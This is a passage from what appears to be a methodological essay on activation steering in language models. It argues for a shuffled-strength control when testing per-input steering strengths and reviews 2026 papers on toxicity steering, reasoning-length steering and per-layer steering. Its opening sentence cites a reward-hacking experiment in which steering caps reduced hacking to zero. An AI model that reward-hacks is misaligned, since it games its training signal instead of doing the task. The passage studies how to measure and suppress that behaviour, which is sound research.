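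In the reward-hacking experiment, the cap and the constant both reduced hacking to zero, so any advantage had to appear in the solve rate, which was too noisy to reveal a modest one. When a behaviour is easy to control, a good adjustable rule can look unnecessary. A mediocre rule can also look good if the constant it is compared with is poorly tuned.

### The shuffled-strength control

None of these experiments tests whether each input needs its own strength. Shuffling the strengths among inputs, as suggested for anti-steerable inputs, would test this, because it changes only which input gets which strength and keeps the vector, the layers and the set of strengths the same.

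In the worked example, a target of 8 changes A, B and C by +7, +3 and −1. The average change is +3, so a constant of 3 is a useful third case.

| Edits | A | B | C | Inputs between 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own strengths: +7, +3, −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Constant: +3, +3, +3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| One shuffled order: −1, +7, +3 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Across the six possible orders, an average of one input falls in the range, which is no better than the constant. The target's success here therefore comes entirely from matching the edits to the inputs.

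The comparison also separates two effects of varying the strength. Suppose that a push of αᵢ on input i changes the behaviour score by about αᵢsᵢ + ½cαᵢ², where sᵢ is how strongly that input responds to a small push and c is the curvature, taken to be the same for all inputs. With bars for averages over inputs, the average changes are:

- own strengths: ᾱs̄ + Cov(α, s) + ½c(ᾱ² + Var(α))
- shuffled strengths, averaged over all orders: ᾱs̄ + ½c(ᾱ² + Var(α))
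- constant of ᾱ: ᾱs̄ + ½cᾱ²

The gap in average response between own and shuffled strengths is Cov(α, s), which is positive if the rule gives higher strengths to inputs that respond more. The gap between shuffled strengths and the constant is ½c · Var(α). If the response levels off at high strengths, c is negative and varying the strength lowers the average response, so a rule has to make up the loss by matching strengths to inputs better. If the goal is to keep responses within a range instead of raising the average, the comparison needs a different score, such as the share of inputs within the range, but the same three cases apply.

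Many methods choose a new strength for every token. Replaying the strengths from one answer on another tests whether they suit the input, and shuffling them within an answer tests whether they suit the individual tokens. Shuffling within answers should make CLAS much worse on the three-field sentiment task, because the coefficient has to change sign between fields.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) includes a similar control for on/off steering. Each method could steer only a set fraction of tokens, all with the same vector, layer and strength. The control was a random gate from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, which steers each token with a fixed probability. One of the paper's own gates, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers the tokens with the lowest projections onto the desired direction. The other, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also becomes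 more likely to steer when recent tokens have fallen short.

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were steered away from toxicity, and towards fear or sadness. When few tokens could be steered, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as the random gate. They also did less damage. With half of the tokens steered away from toxicity on ordinary instructions, Gemma's perplexity was 24.5 with CFP and 30.2 with the random gate. It was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. The choice of tokens therefore mattered, but steering every token still changed the behaviour most. That method was tested at only one strength, and a weaker constant on every token might have matched CFP.

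Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found no such benefit on a different task. VERS shortens a model's reasoning by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, which discourages the model from rechecking its work. On school mathematics, this cut token use by 46 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, partly because some checks are useful. A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to begin (AUC 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet a gate based on the probe gave no better balance between length and accuracy than skipping the steering at the same share of paragraph breaks at random.

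*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that shuffled layers instead of strengths. Each input was steered at the layers chosen for another input that needed steering in the same direction. Steering at the input's own layers worked better in all twelve combinations of task and model. Some advantage was to be expected, because an exhaustive search had picked those layers for their effect on that input.

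Nobody seems to have published the shuffle for graded strengths. Adding it to most existing experiments would take little work, because an adjustable method already computes the strengths and the shuffled run needs no further training. The shuffled strengths and the constant should each get their own sweep of overall strength, so that neither does worse merely because its average strength was too large or too small.
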